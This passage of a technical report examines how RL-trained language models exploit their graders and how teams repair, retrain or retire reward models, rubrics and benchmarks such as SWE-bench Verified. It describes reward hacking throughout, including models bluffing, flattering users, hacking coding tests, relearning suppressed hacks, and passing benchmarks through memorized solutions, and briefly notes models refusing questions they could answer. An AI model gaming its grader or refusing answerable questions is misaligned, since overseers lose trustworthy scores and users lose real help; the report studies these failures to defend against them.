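Here $c$ is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the key. $B$ is the total for behaviour, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The factor $c\,\sigma(c)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one.

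Suppose a wrong answer scores 0 for correctness and 0.6 for behaviour, while a half-right answer scores 0.5 for correctness and 0 for behaviour. Adding the scores gives the answers 0.6 and 0.5, so training favours the wrong one. The new formula gives them 0 and 0.5.

Verma reports that this stopped the hacking. In a later comparison, a run without the factor did worse but didn't collapse, so the factor may help without being essential. The evidence is one practitioner's account of a 4-billion-parameter agent. The method also fails when tasks are so hard that nearly every answer scores 0, because the behaviour points almost never count.

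The formula has two other weaknesses. It relies entirely on the correctness score, so if a lenient judge gives that score, any wrong answer it accepts earns the behaviour points too. $B$ also includes deductions for wasteful searches, which no longer apply to wrong answers.

### Can repairs keep up?

A sceptic could object that each of these repairs fixes only one flaw. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores highest, which is rarely the behaviour developers want. Each repair rules out one higher-scoring alternative, but longer and more complex tasks create new ones, and more computing power helps training find them faster. Meanwhile, people can label only so many examples of what they want. On this view, sufficiently strong training will eventually exploit any grader that people keep patching by hand.

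Some of the evidence fits this. In the counselling run with penalties, Dynalize was still adding new penalties at step 187 of 200, and the MindEval score had fallen from 3.92 to 3.80 by the end. The retrained reward model failed within a single run.

But a repair is useful if quality keeps rising for as long as the team plans to train. The penalties met that standard reasonably well. In both tasks, the final model trained with them scored higher than the best model trained without them, so stopping the run without penalties early would not have done as well. Rubric dropout doesn't meet that standard, because stopping early works better.

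The objection also assumes that developers have already given the grader all the information they have about what they want, and often they haven't. In the reading-comprehension experiment that Fluri and colleagues examined, the reward model had never received the story. Supplying missing information is much easier than anticipating every exploit. Still, these experiments used models of at most 35 billion parameters and, in most cases, a few hundred training steps. They show that repairs can make training useful for longer, but not how much longer at the scale of a frontier model.

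### An acceptance test for a repaired grader

The team should first test a repaired grader on the old exploits. They can measure the repeat rate $R$, as in the test for replacement graders, but should hold out some of the old grader's errors before the repair begins. Otherwise a retrained reward model might pass by memorizing its new training examples.

Next, the team should test cases that the repair should leave alone. The most informative ones resemble the fault but aren't faulty, such as a long answer to a question that needs one, agreement with a user who is right, or a goblin in a fairy tale. Sycophancy corrections fail on this kind of case. The team should decide in advance how much lost accuracy it will accept. Fein and colleagues allowed 5 percentage points, which is generous because it lets a grader that is right 80% of the time make a quarter more mistakes.

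A grader that passes both checks can still fail in training, as the length penalty showed, so the team needs a short new training run. This run should start from a model that has never trained against the old grader, as in the retraining test for diagnosing a grader, and a second run should use the old grader for comparison. As a preliminary check that takes less compute, the team can sample many answers to each prompt, keep the one the repaired grader scores highest, and see what those answers have in common. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting models of different origins.

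Even a short test has to run longer than the old grader took to fail. In the dropout experiments, the ordinary rubric seemed to work for about the first 200 steps, so it would have passed a 100-step test.

A repair can also make the grader look safer than it is by changing the scale of the scores. If the repair halves every score, the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the scores, so the model moves less. The team should compare the spread of scores before and after the repair and adjust $\beta$ to match.

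Measuring true quality during the run requires a held-out check. For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no outside judge. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In their four main runs, the gap tracked the frontier judges' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked. But it still measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

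Finally, the team counts faults in the answers from both runs, including faults that nobody was trying to fix. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A fixed list would have missed "Talk soon.", so somebody should also read a sample of high-scoring answers, or have a language model search them for new habits. The count should cover how often each fault occurs, because two new faults in 1% of answers matter less than one in half of them. Combined with the change in true quality, the count gives the result of the repair:

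| True quality | Other faults unchanged | Other faults changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The repair worked | It helped, but with side effects |
| Stays level | It had no useful effect | It swapped one fault for another |
| Falls | It overcorrected | It swapped one fault for another and did harm |

Suppose the old fault drops from 40% of answers to 5%, a new one rises from 2% to 45%, and quality stays the same. The grader has stopped rewarding the old fault, but it isn't ready for a full training run. The answers with the new fault serve as the past exploits in the next repair.

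## Updating the grader and the model together

A repaired grader can pass all its checks and still become unreliable, because training changes the answers it has to grade. Suppose a grader is right about 99% of ordinary answers but only 10% of bluffs, meaning confident answers with invented support. If a share $b$ of the model's answers are bluffs, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.99\,(1-b) + 0.10\,b$$

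In an invented example, a grader is right 98% of the time when 1% of the model's answers are bluffs. If training raises that share to 40%, the same grader is right 63% of the time. Bluffs spread because the grader passes them, so training moves the model towards the answers that the grader judges least accurately.

A set of 1,000 training pairs for the reward model would contain only about 20 bluffs if the answers came from the first model, but about 800 if they came from the later one. This difference is the main argument for updating the grader as the model changes. Many reward models also lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the solutions changes, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

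### A reward predictor trained only at the start

This problem appeared in early work on learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. A reward predictor learned from these choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. The person kept making new comparisons throughout training, though less and less often.

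In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same sequence of moves in endless volleys. These comparisons came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result. The predictor had learned only part of the real reward, probably because early clips of the agent contain many lost points and few won ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

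### Four rounds of new comparisons

Developers of language models often update the grader and the model together in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a language model with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million. In each round, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human judges, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new small reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every variant.

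The researchers also used the large reward model's score, called the "gold" score, as the measure of true quality. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. The table shows how results in the later rounds depended on which comparisons the researchers kept and where they restarted the language model.

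| Choice | Variant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds pooled | Best gold scores, with a steady lead between 50 and 200 nats |
| Comparisons | Equal samples from every round, with a fixed total | Slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Comparisons | Newest round only | Much better than round one, and still above zero past 200 nats |
| Starting model | Original model | Most reliable |
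| Starting model | A blend of the last round's first and final models | Better each round on average, but behind restarting |
| Starting model | Last round's final model | Average gold score never above zero in rounds three and four |

The newest-only variant gives the clearest evidence for updating. Its reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons in round four, just as in round one, so it improved because the comparisons covered a later model's answers. The pooled variant had 4,000 comparisons by then, and much of its lead probably came from the extra data. When the researchers kept the old rounds but held the total number of comparisons fixed, the results were only a little better than with the newest round alone.

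Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping the old comparisons. Averaging the scores or the weights of every round's reward model did about as well as using only the newest model. But with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the comparisons by round four.

Most variants gained little after round three, and all of them still showed a small amount of exploitation after round four. The experiment could also understate the problem, because one large reward model both supplied the labels and measured the result. If the language model learned to exploit a flaw in that reward model, the exploitation would look like progress.

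More rounds might not remove the rest. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers it has encouraged gives the same reward model back:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\left[\ell(x,y;\phi)\right]$$

Here $\phi^*$ denotes the stable reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the set of answers from a language model trained against it, and $\ell$ is the reward model's training loss. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches such a point, but only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition. If two styles of answer score 0.50 and 0.51, a change of 0.02 can reverse which one training favours. Retraining could therefore keep replacing one exploit with another, and four rounds are too few to show whether it would.

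### A better grader for an already damaged model

Continuing to train the last model worked badly even though its grader kept improving. One likely reason is that when a grader stops rewarding a fault, the fault stops growing but doesn't shrink. In the earlier example, one round of training raised a fault from 1% of answers to 60%. A new grader would have to penalize the fault as heavily as the old one rewarded it to bring it back to 1%, while restarting from the original model does so immediately.

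Wolf and colleagues give another reason. Long training had made the model's answers less varied, so even a good grader had fewer alternatives to reward. Blending in the earlier weights helped on average but didn't fix the most damaged runs.

Damaged models can recover, at least in their visible behaviour, when the new reward is accurate. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examines a coding model that had learned to exploit its tests, with a hacking rate of about 0.40. After the researchers switched to a reward for real solutions for 80 steps, the rate fell to 0.03. When they restored the flawed reward, the rate reached 0.25 within 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps the original model had taken to reach that level. This shows that a suppressed fault can return under an unchanged grader, and faster than it first developed, which the experiments on model-only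 repair had left open.

Closing only some of the loopholes was much less effective. Three other branches from the same checkpoint each still rewarded one kind of hack, such as making the program exit early. After 60 steps, the model had switched to the hack that was still rewarded, which made up 85–91% of all hacking in its branch and had a rate of 0.49 to 0.61.

### Updating the grader at every step

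Some methods update the grader at every training step, which leaves the model less time to exploit any one version. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that receives the correct answer along with the solution from the model being trained.

The trained model writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores them. A separate program then checks their final answers against the answer key. A language model rewrites a solution whose answer matches so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new answer is wrong. The reward model then trains on the pair like any other comparison, with the original preferred to the rewritten version.

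The answer-checking program keeps the reward model's scores tied to whether solutions are correct. Like many such checkers, it often rejects correct solutions but rarely accepts wrong ones. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted (96%) were correct.

Even this figure depends on the trained model. The program accepted 63% of the right solutions and 2.7% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if the model solved only one problem in five, 85% of the accepted solutions would be right. A larger share of the examples labelled correct would therefore be wrong on hard problems.

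Hong and colleagues trained two small models with each kind of reward and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Answer-checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy collapsed around step 120 as its training reward approached the maximum of 1. The reward stayed near 0.5 when the reward model was updated. The collapse may have been worse than reported, because the five scores behind the 38.9% figure have an average of 29.2%.

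Updating the grader and the model together clearly prevented the collapse, but it beat the answer-checking program by only half a point. A team that already has such a program for every prompt would gain little from the extra reward model. The method might be more useful where a program can check only some of the prompts, but these experiments didn't test that.

It is also unclear why the updates worked. The spoiled copies weren't examples of the exploit that fooled the frozen reward model. The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout training, close to the frozen one's 89.4%, so that test couldn't distinguish the reward model that failed from the one that didn't. Perhaps the updates changed the scores often enough that no exploit kept earning high scores for long. Training the reward model on more of its original data at each step would help test that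 idea.

### Rubrics that change with the model

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so several recent methods train a model to write new rubrics as training proceeds. The new rubrics are meant partly to prevent hacking and partly to keep distinguishing between answers as the graded model improves. Most of its answers may come to satisfy an old rubric, and it learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores.

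Changing the rubrics on a fixed schedule doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model to answer prompts and write rubrics in alternating phases. All answers to a prompt got the same score for 27–32% of prompts up to step 800, then for 44% at step 1,000. The model's average score on outside benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points over the second half of training. Equal scores can mean that the rubric is too easy or that the answers are nearly identical, and only the first calls for a new rubric.

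Rewarding a rubric for separating answers can also reward criteria that rank them backwards, as *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns $v(1-v)$, which is highest when half of them do. If half the answers to a medical question give the right dose, the criterion "gives the right dose" earns 0.25, and so does "does not give the right dose".

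The method therefore also uses a separate set of answers with a known ranking. The rubric writer doesn't see these answers, but it gets a higher reward if its rubric puts them in the right order. In the study's experiments, updated graders gave better supervision than old ones. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, also uses a model trained this way in its search tool, where it increased searches and time spent, though neither measure shows that the answers became more accurate.

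In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such an anchor. At each step, one copy of a model writes answers to a medical question, another writes rubrics, and a frozen judge scores every answer against every rubric. The rubric writer earns rewards for giving the answers different scores and for varied criteria. It also earns more if its rubric resembles the researchers' existing rubric for the question, and if revising an answer with its rubric raises that answer's score on the existing one.

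In the version without an anchor, the researchers removed the existing rubrics and measured each revision with the same new rubric that had guided it. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on example answers. The first two benchmarks are medical, and the other two test general conversation and instruction following.

| Training reward | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | FollowBench |
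|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Existing rubrics, fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| New rubrics, with an anchor | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| New rubrics, no anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without the anchor, the model improved almost as much on HealthBench, the benchmark closest to its training data, but got worse on the other three. A team that looked only at HealthBench would have thought the anchor hardly mattered.

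These results call for caution because each row is a single run and the same judge was used for training and evaluation. The original Qwen model scored 56.0% on RaR-Medicine and 47.8% on FollowBench, so part of the anchored version's gain only recovers performance lost in fine-tuning.

### How updating both can go wrong

Updating the grader and the model together can fail in ways that training against a frozen grader can't. There is less evidence for these failures than for the failures of frozen graders.

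| Failure | Visible sign | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader forgets old exploits | It accepts more of a stored set of past exploits | Include old exploits in every update, and reserve others for testing | Indirect |
| The model influences the grader's labels | The grader agrees with its new labels but not with independent ones | Get some labels from tests, answer keys or people who can check the facts | Mostly argument |
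| The grader and the model come to share a taste | The grader's scores rise while results on unfamiliar tasks fall | Anchor the grader to an outside standard | One comparison, with single runs |

#### Forgotten exploits

Once a model stops using an exploit, its new answers contain few examples of it. A grader that trains only on those answers may gradually stop penalizing the exploit, and the model can then benefit from it again. The exploit could return quickly, as it did in the coding experiment, where a model that had dropped its hacks relearned them in 22 steps.

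None of these studies follows an exploit through the whole cycle of being penalized, forgotten and relearned. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that forgetting was a minor problem over four rounds, because using only the newest comparisons worked almost as well as sampling the same number from every round. But they measured overall quality and didn't track particular exploits.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) stores past exploits to help keep the grader from forgetting them. Each grader update trains on a mix of these stored examples and the model's latest answers. When the store is full, the method discards the examples that the grader now recognizes easily. This makes training more efficient, but it also removes the examples that would show whether the grader later forgets them. A team should therefore keep a second set of exploits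 that it never trains on or discards, and measure the grader's repeat rate on that set after every update.

A team can add criteria to a rubric without dropping the old ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises its criteria in response to the model's errors but preserves the requirements of the original rubric. But as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, rubrics that change during training, like penalties written during training, adapt only to behaviour the model has already shown.

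#### Labels that the model has influenced

Retraining a grader on fresh labels helps only if the labels are right. If a model has become better at flattery or bluffing, people comparing its answers may choose the ones that flatter or bluff, and the next reward model will learn to prefer them. The thumbs ratings used to train GPT-4o carried this risk. A model can also pass on a fault without any grader, as when OpenAI reused answers containing goblins for fine-tuning.

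Chen and colleagues go further and use the old rubric's scores as labels. When a rubric gives varied answers nearly equal scores, their method stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. It then rewards a new rubric for separating the two in the same order. If that order is wrong, the new rubric gets a larger reward for making the mistake larger. The order is also least reliable in these cases, because the old rubric's scores were so close. When all the scores are equal, an arbitrary rule decides which answer counts as better.

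Despite this, the method did well on outside measures. After 500 updates, its model averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for the best method with a fixed schedule. The judge using its rubrics also picked the better answer more often on RewardBench 2 (49.2% versus 46.0%). Labels from inside the loop therefore aren't always harmful, at least over a short run. The judge itself stayed frozen, which may have limited any harm.

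A team can detect the problem by having a small sample of the latest answers labelled independently, for example by people who see the correct answer or the source document. If the updated grader agrees with 90% of its new training labels but only 65% of the independent ones, more training labels of the same kind won't help.

#### A shared taste

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a grader and a model without outside grounding can settle into shared shortcuts, though they argue this rather than measure it. Ding and colleagues' version without an anchor shows how it could happen. Suppose a rubric asks every answer to end with a disclaimer. The model adds one, its score on that rubric rises, and the rubric writer earns a reward for giving useful advice. Nothing in the loop tests whether the disclaimer helped anyone. Zhou's model, which trained on its own verdicts,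 is an extreme case of the same problem.

The fall on unfamiliar tasks fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Fixed rubrics, which can't adapt to the model's preferences, caused about as large a fall. Narrow training on medical questions could explain both falls. Ding and colleagues also suggest that the rubric writer without an anchor drifted towards safety, because it judged 54% of safety comparisons correctly and the original model only 29%. But the fine-tuned model had already reached 57.5% before joint training began, so most of that change came from fine-tuning.

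A stronger test would have people, or at least judges from outside the loop, compare answers from the beginning and end of training. *MetaRubric* uses a panel of three stronger judges on separate prompts. This is better than relying on the training judge, but such judges can make the same mistakes.

Using one set of weights for the model and its grader may add a risk. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, choose the better of two programs and repair failing ones. Over six rounds, its pass rate on training problems rose from 59% to 70%, while its accuracy on HumanEval fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. By round five, its KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs.

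Software tests supplied the reward throughout, so the model couldn't have gained by grading itself leniently. Training on the extra tasks seems to have changed its weights in ways that made its programs worse. But accuracy fell by only about four problems out of 164 in a single run, and the repair task counted 20 times as much as the comparison task, so learning to grade may not have caused the drop. Chen and colleagues also used one set of weights and got good results. Keeping the grader's weights separate is a sensible precaution, but these experiments don't show that it is necessary.

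## When to keep, retrain or retire a grader

A team with a flawed grader can keep it and monitor it, correct one flaw, retrain it, use it only for reporting, or retire it. To choose, the team needs independent labels for a few hundred of the current model's answers. Comparing these labels with the grader's verdicts shows which answers the grader misjudges and whether its mistakes have anything in common.

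| Choice | Signs that favour it | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and watch | True quality still rises with the score, and the errors have no pattern | Fresh labels at regular intervals | A flaw spreads between checks |
| Correct one flaw | Most of the errors share one feature | A small change and a short training run to test it | The model moves to another fault |
| Retrain | The errors have several patterns, or grew as the model's answers changed | New comparisons of the current model's answers | The model has influenced the new labels |
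| Report only | The trained model exploits the grader, but the grader still marks other models' answers well | A new reward for training | Models that trained against it look better than they are |
| Retire | Scores hardly separate good answers from bad ones, and repairs have failed | A replacement, and new scores for old models | The replacement has flaws that nobody has found |

A team can consider the choices in roughly this order. If true quality still rises with the score, the team can keep the grader even if it makes many mistakes, because mistakes without a pattern mostly slow training down. If quality has stopped rising, somebody should read the misgraded answers. If most of them share one feature, the team can correct for that feature and run the acceptance test for a repaired grader. If they share several features, or the corrected grader fails the test, the team should retrain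 the grader on the current model's answers. If that fails too, the team should stop using the grader for rewards and decide whether its scores are still worth reporting.

Retraining won't help a grader that lacks information it needs, like the reward model that never received the story its questions were about. The team should stop training against the grader while it decides what to do, since further training is likely to reinforce the fault.

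### How much an acceptance is worth

In the earlier example, a model was right half the time ($a = 0.5$) and its grader accepted 95% of right answers ($T = 0.95$). During training, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted, $F$, rose from 0.45 to 0.85. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

The share of accepted answers that are right falls from $0.475/0.70$, or 68%, at the start to $0.475/0.90$, or 53%, at the end. Half of this model's answers are right, so an acceptance used to raise the chance that an answer is right by 18 points and now raises it by 3. A rejection is still fairly good evidence that an answer is wrong, because only 25% of rejected answers are right, but the grader now rejects just one answer in ten.

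Mutual information combines both kinds of verdict in a single number. When half the answers are right, a perfect grader supplies 1 bit of information per answer. This grader supplied 0.24 bits at the start of training and 0.02 at the end.

The loss makes real progress hard to see. Suppose the next version of the model is right 60% of the time instead of 50%. With $F$ at 0.45, acceptance rises by 5 points, and a standard statistical test needs about 1,250 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. With $F$ at 0.85, acceptance rises by only 1 point, and the test needs about 13,500.

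A team could probably afford the extra grader calls, but they wouldn't help if $F$ differed between the two versions. At this stage, a 2-point difference in $F$ changes acceptance as much as a 10-point gain in accuracy does. The team can't tell whether $F$ or accuracy changed without labelling answers independently, and once it has those labels, it hardly needs the grader. This is a reason to retire a grader even if it still runs reliably and gives repeatable scores.

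The grader in this example stayed the same, and $F$ rose because the model's answers changed. A test on answers written before training would still give 0.45. The same thing happened with the strongest judge in Wang's study. Between the start of training and late in training, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 16% to 47% for the smaller model and from 22% to 54% for the larger one. A test of whether to retire a grader therefore has to use the current model's answers.

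The example also shows why keeping an exploited grader for reporting can be unfair. Suppose a second model is also right half the time but was never trained against this grader, and the grader still accepts only 45% of that model's wrong answers. The grader accepts 90% of the first model's answers and 70% of the second's, so the first model appears to lead by 20 points although the two are equally accurate. The grader's scores are safest for comparing models that were neither trained against it nor trained on data it selected.

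### OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

A grader used only for reporting can also lose its value. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with test suites that pass or fail a model's code. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 to fix an older benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the older problems, with three assigned to each, to filter out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

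On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting further gains. It audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

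The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution failed if it used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 found hard. It means about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

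Some models passed flawed tests, apparently because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which release of the software had added it. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. A higher score could therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming.

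Removing the flawed problems would have been a smaller change, but models may have memorized solutions to the sound problems too, so retiring the tests is easier to defend than correcting them. OpenAI's conclusion applied only to frontier models at current levels of performance, and the same tests could still be useful for comparing weaker models.

### A replacement with its own flaws

OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 of them broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the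 benchmark was broken.

Many of the flaws were the same kinds as before, but some let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. Models' pass rate had also risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the sound ones could contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks.

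Before OpenAI dropped the benchmark, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had removed it from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks. Nobody outside the company can therefore remove the broken tasks and recalculate earlier models' scores. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail showing what reviewers checked and removed, the tests' unstated requirements, and what its owners did about leaked solutions. Ganhotra also proposes a separate score for any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

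### When a new version of a judge is a different grader

Sometimes a provider replaces or withdraws a judge before its users have decided whether to keep it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark student essays in Portuguese and then in English. The provider stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 between the two rounds, so the study has no usable English results for that model.

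The study also compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and average scores changed in all five. The largest change was a drop of 133 points, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A school that made this switch without checking would think its students' writing had become much worse.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such replacements on research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 had the most serious failure, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a person reading only the comments wouldn't have noticed. When the researchers used the scores to pick the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection differed from the old version's.

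Zhang and Yang recommend different responses depending on how a new judge changes the scores. If scores have risen or fallen but the order of the answers is about the same, a team can adjust the new scores to match the old scale. If the order has changed, no adjustment can restore it, so the team has to re-score old answers or keep the old judge. If scores have bunched together, the team shouldn't use the new judge. Zhang and Yang propose telling these cases apart with about 200 calls on a fixed set of answers.

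A small audit can underestimate how much verdicts change when a new grader replaces an old one. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 12.5% of the 48 audited cases. On a larger pool of proposals they disagreed in 33%, and adjusting the scores reduced this only to 19%.

### Keeping old and new scores comparable

A grader's version should cover everything that can change a verdict: the model, the prompt, the rubric's wording, the pass mark and the code that reads the verdict. Weng and colleagues showed that rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning can flip some judges' verdicts, so even a tidied rubric needs a new version number. Their proposed "Judge Card" also records the date of the last audit and how many times the judge ran on each answer. Every published score should include the version of the grader that produced it.

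Before changing graders, a team should score the same set of answers with the old and new graders. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

If its labels are trusted, the same set can also put both graders on one scale. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays for each version and removed, on average, almost all of the false 133-point drop, although a single adjustment could still be off by about 13 points. Across the panel, the judges' typical error on individual essays fell only from 191 points to 160, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't fix disagreements about particular essays.

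A team that ranks models should therefore re-score the earlier models' answers with the new grader. It can do this only if it kept the answers as well as the scores. If it can't re-score everything, it can at least score the main models on both versions, as Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) does for a programming benchmark.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
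| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

SWE-2 dropped from third place to last among these six models, so no single correction applied to all the old scores would produce the new ones. Version 2.0 has both harder tasks and stricter criteria, and we can't tell from the table how much each change affected the scores.

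The fixed set also helps when a score changes and nobody knows why. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. Those answers never change, so if their scores do, the judge must have changed. This method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which Li secretly replaced it with a different model. The common alternative, testing the latest scores again after every new answer, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because with so many tests, random variation is likely to look like a trend at some point.

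A fixed set of answers can't show that a model has learned to exploit its grader, because neither those answers nor the grader has changed, so the scores stay the same. A team needs the fixed set to detect changes in the grader and newly labelled answers to detect changes in the model.

A library of past exploits is also worth keeping. Each entry should record the prompt, the answer, the correct verdict and the version of the grader that got it wrong. The library can then be used to test the repeat rate of any future grader. Each exploit should be paired with a similar but sound answer, to test for false rejects.

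The other is a reserve grader that nobody uses to train a model, choose between versions or select data. Where possible, it should be a different kind of grader from the one used in training, because another LLM judge may accept the same convincing mistakes. People with access to the correct answers could fill this role. If the team starts using the reserve to supply rewards, it needs a new reserve.

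Official guidance on these matters is at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026, and said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. More specific advice on judge versions comes from individual studies such as Sunkavalli's and Zhang and Yang's.

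### Models and data shaped by the old grader

Retiring a grader doesn't remove its effects from models already trained with it. The most reliable remedy is to restart from a model that was never trained with that grader, as in the experiments with repeated rounds of training. When that is too expensive, the team has to find out what the current model learned from the old grader.

Overall accuracy may not show that a model no longer answers one kind of question, as with the models in Yue and Vance's experiments that stopped naming the capitals of former states. Yue and Vance recommend breaking down a trained model's refusals by kind of question. Their models still knew most of the answers they refused to give, so retraining with a corrected grader might restore those answers fairly quickly, but Yue and Vance didn't test this.

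The old grader's effects also remain in the data. A team should trace every set of examples that the grader scored or selected, including fine-tuning data, pairs for direct preference optimization and the training data of other graders. Otherwise the fault can return even after the grader is gone, as could have happened with OpenAI's goblins. Labelling data with the grader's version makes these sets much easier to find.

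Re-scoring the data with the new grader removes examples that the old one wrongly accepted, but it doesn't bring back good answers that the old one rejected, because they are no longer in the set. If false rejects were the problem, the team has to recover the discarded answers or generate new ones.

### Which thresholds have evidence behind them

Some of the numbers in this procedure come from experiments, and others are conventions or one organization's judgement.

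| Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|
| 20 fixed answers to detect a changed judge, or 100 for a small change | Measured by Sunkavalli on five version changes in essay marking |
| 30 to 100 human-scored answers to adjust a new judge's scale | Measured by Sunkavalli on the same essays |
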